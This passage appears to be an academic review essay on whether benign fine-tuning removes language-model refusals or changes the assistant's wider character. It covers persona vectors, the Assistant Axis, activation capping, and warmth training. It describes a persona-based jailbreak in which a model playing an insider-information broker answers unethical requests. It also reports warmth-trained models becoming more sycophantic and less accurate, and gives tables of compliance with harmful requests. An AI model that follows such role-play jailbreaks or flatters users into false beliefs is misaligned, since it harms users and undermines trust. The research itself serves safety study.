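Questionnaires only pick up traits that somebody thought to ask about, and small changes can be lost in the noise. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed a more sensitive tool in *Persona Vectors*. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, the method takes a description of a trait and subtracts the model's average activations without the trait from those with it. As with the refusal direction, adding the resulting vector strengthens the behaviour and subtracting it weakens it. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), the earlier work covered sycophancy, hallucination and ethical alignment, among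 other traits, and showed that the vectors can detect behavioural shifts caused by fine-tuning. It would be informative to apply them to models trained on unmodified, harmless data and measure refusals in the same models. If sycophancy moved along its vector only in the models that lost refusals, that would count against the removal reading.

Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that represents the assistant as a whole. They prompted three open models to play 275 roles, such as reviewer and ghost, and asked the same 240 questions in every role. The Assistant Axis is the difference between a model's average activations when it answers as itself and its average activations when it plays the roles. A model's position on this axis shows how far it is from its usual persona.

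They used the axis to track drift within conversations and left the effects of further training to future work. Coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks kept the models near their usual persona, while emotional disclosures and questions about the models' own nature moved them away from it. If training causes drift in a similar way, arithmetic and coding data are unlikely to move the assistant far from its character, although the comparison is loose.

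In one of their conversations, refusal did return along with the persona. A user told Qwen 3 32B to act as a broker of insider information, and it began answering unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the model's activations moved back to the Assistant's usual range. In half of the runs, the model refused the next harmful request, which was for help getting a fake passport.

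None of the ordinary questions mentioned safety, so this is close to the test that a safety prompt can't provide. But it is a single conversation, and the questions also separated the broker instruction from the final request. The model might have started refusing again only because that instruction had less influence by then.

Lu and colleagues also developed activation capping, which stops a model's activations from moving too far from the Assistant's end of the axis. It reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on general tests. Researchers could apply it to a model that had lost refusals after benign training, using the axis from the original model. If the model started refusing harmful requests again without also refusing harmless ones, that would suggest it had drifted away from the Assistant. But persona-based jailbreaks work by giving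 the model another persona, so success against them doesn't guarantee that capping would restore refusals lost in benign training.

### Training for warmth

Some developers change an assistant's manner on purpose. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers to be warmer while preserving their content. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each model with its original version.

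Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points across tests of general knowledge, common falsehoods, disinformation and medicine. The gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Warmth training also made the models more sycophantic, increasing errors by 11 points when users stated a false belief. Yet the warm and original models refused AdvBench's harmful requests at similar rates.

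General damage can't explain most of this. Scores on MMLU and school arithmetic barely changed, except that the smallest model dropped 8.6 points on MMLU. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. So warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, made the models less reliable.

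This is probably the best evidence that changing one trait can change others. The training answers were meant to keep their factual content, but the models became less willing to correct people. The character reading predicts this kind of spread. It doesn't so easily predict that refusals would stay the same, since a model reluctant to contradict people might also be reluctant to refuse them.

However, the training data may have helped preserve refusals. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted the conversations into six types and sampled equally from each, and one type consisted of answers that apologised or declined. About a sixth of the conversations therefore gave the models some practice in declining, even if many of these weren't refusals of anything dangerous. A stricter test would leave out this type of conversation. It would also help to measure refusals in the cold models, because a terse,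 unemotional assistant is close to the blunt character that, on the character reading, leads to lost refusals.

### Warm answers and disagreeable users

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) appears to contradict the result on refusals. They say that warmth training makes models easier to jailbreak, and that adding low agreeableness to the data reduces this effect. Agreeableness is one of the five main traits in personality psychology, and people low in it tend to be sceptical and blunt.

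The researchers rewrote the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical. They did not train a disagreeable assistant, as the title might suggest. In one dataset they left the assistant's answers unchanged, and in another they also made the answers warm and calming. They compared these with the warm rewriting that Ibrahim and colleagues had used. The table gives the share of 300 harmful requests that each model did not refuse.

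| Model | Before training | Warm answers | Blunt users, original answers | Blunt users, warm and calming answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 38.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 49.0% | 35.7% | 41.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 60.7% | 36.0% | 32.3% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7% | 56.3% | 22.3% | 27.7% |

Warmth training made two models comply more and two comply less, so the table doesn't support a general claim that warmth weakens refusal. Llama's result reveals little about lost refusals because the model rarely refused before the training. The effect on Qwen depended on the test. After warmth training, it complied with more of these direct requests, but its rate of harmful answers on another set, which included jailbreaks, fell from 78.5% to 32.1%.

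The two studies differ in at least three ways that could explain the conflict.

- Cheung and Yang used a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴, twenty times the one that Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models, and trained for up to five epochs instead of using the version from the second. In earlier experiments, high learning rates did much more damage to refusals.
- Cheung and Yang say that their source data contained no explicit refusals, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately included conversations of that kind.
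- Ibrahim and colleagues used a judge model to score answers to harmful requests and checked a sample against human ratings. Cheung and Yang used a keyword test for stock refusal phrases, so a warm refusal in unusual words would count as compliance.

The learning rate seems the most likely main cause. Models in both studies learned to write more warmly, but those trained at a lower learning rate kept their refusals. Similarly, a learning-rate warm-up helped preserve Llama's refusals when it was trained to write summaries. If so, a warm manner doesn't in itself weaken refusals, but nobody has trained the same model on the same warm data at both rates.

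The benefit of disagreeable users is also hard to interpret. Training with blunt users and unchanged assistant answers produced lower compliance than warmth training in all four models. But Cheung and Yang didn't train a model on the original conversations, so the original answers might have done as well without the blunt users. In the set with warm and calming answers, the rewriting instructions required the assistant to refuse harmful requests when needed. The keyword test may also make models that apologise a lot look safer than they are. When asked how to torture someone, one of these models said that it was sorry but not quite sure what the user meant, which is safe but closer to confusion than to a careful character.

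Cheung and Yang's measurements count against their suggestion that warmth and compliance point in similar directions in a model's activations, so that training for one increases the other. In the three models that started with some safety training, the average cosine between the two directions was between 0.03 and 0.07, so they were nearly perpendicular. Warmth training lowered the cosine further in all three, including the two that became more compliant. The method was rough, since it labelled prompts as complied with or refused according to what Llama did, but the results give no reason to think that making a model warmer must make it more compliant.

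### Where the studies fall

The table sorts these studies into the four outcomes. It also includes, for comparison, Arditi and colleagues' removal of the refusal direction, which involved no training.

| Study and change to the model | Refusals | Other traits | Benign training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues: refusal direction removed | Lost | Mostly kept | No training |
| Betley and colleagues: trained to accept harmful requests | Lost | Mostly kept | No |
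| Betley and colleagues: insecure code | Partly kept | Changed | No |
| Domingues and colleagues: narrow bad data | Mostly kept on average | Changed | No |
| Domingues and colleagues: same prompts, good answers | Probably kept | Kept | Yes |
| *Objective Matters*: ordinary training, small budgets | Mostly kept | Kept | Yes |
| *Objective Matters*: ordinary training, large budgets | Weaker under jailbreaks | Dark traits up, others stable | Yes |
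| Ibrahim and colleagues: warm answers | Kept | Less accurate, more sycophantic | Nearly, but with some refusals |
| Cheung and Yang: warm answers, three models with some safety training | Worse in two, better in one | Warmer, honesty not tested | Nearly, but meant to change manner |

The rows without benign training show that refusal and other traits can change independently. A model can stop refusing and otherwise seem normal, or keep refusing and become deceptive. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all of a persona's traits change together.

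Among the benign rows, only the large-budget runs in *Objective Matters* used ordinary data, weakened resistance to harmful requests and included a measurement of other traits. But those models were tested with jailbreak prompts and lost far less resistance than the chat models that Guo and colleagues trained on 100 Alpaca examples. Nobody in these studies tested whether a model that had lost its refusals as severely as those chat models, but kept its general ability, flattered users or hid its uncertainty.

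### The reply that refusal is itself a trait

A defender of the character reading can say that this search for other changes is unnecessary, because refusing to help with a crime is part of the assistant's careful character. On this view, an assistant that no longer refuses already has a slightly different character.

This is true in one sense, and no experiment could refute it. But if refusal were the only trait that changed, no observation could distinguish the two readings, and training the refusals back in would fully repair the model on either one. The reply only renames the removal reading and gives a developer no reason to look for further damage.

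It becomes testable if its defenders say in advance which other traits should change along with refusal, and by how much. Lu and colleagues' 275 roles suggest one way to do this. Researchers could prompt the original model to play each role, then measure how often it refuses harmful requests (R) and how often it adds a sensible caution to an answer about medicines (T). Across the roles, the slope

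b = Cov(R, T) / Var(R)

gives the change in cautions that usually goes with a change in refusals. The character reading would then predict that a fine-tuned model's cautions change by about

ΔT = b · ΔR

If b is 0.4 and benign training reduces refusals by 30 percentage points, cautions should fall by about 12 points. The removal reading predicts little or no change. Similar calculations for flattery, admissions of ignorance and stated values would give a set of expected changes, which would be much harder to match by accident than a single change.

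Roles such as smuggler or saboteur could dominate the test's slope, so researchers should check that the prediction holds without them. They should also use models that have kept their general ability, and compare each with a copy that learned the same task but kept its refusals. Otherwise, a loss of cautions might only reflect the new answer style, since a model trained on short summaries will probably leave out warnings whatever its character.

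Asking the model about itself could provide a further check. Lu and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuned models can describe behaviours they have learned, even without seeing examples of them. If a model that had stopped refusing still described itself as an assistant that turns down dangerous requests, that would fit the removal reading better, because its self-description would not have changed with its behaviour. If it described itself as helping with whatever people ask, that would give some support to the character reading. Such answers are only weak evidence, because a model may repeat a description from its earlier training without acting on it.
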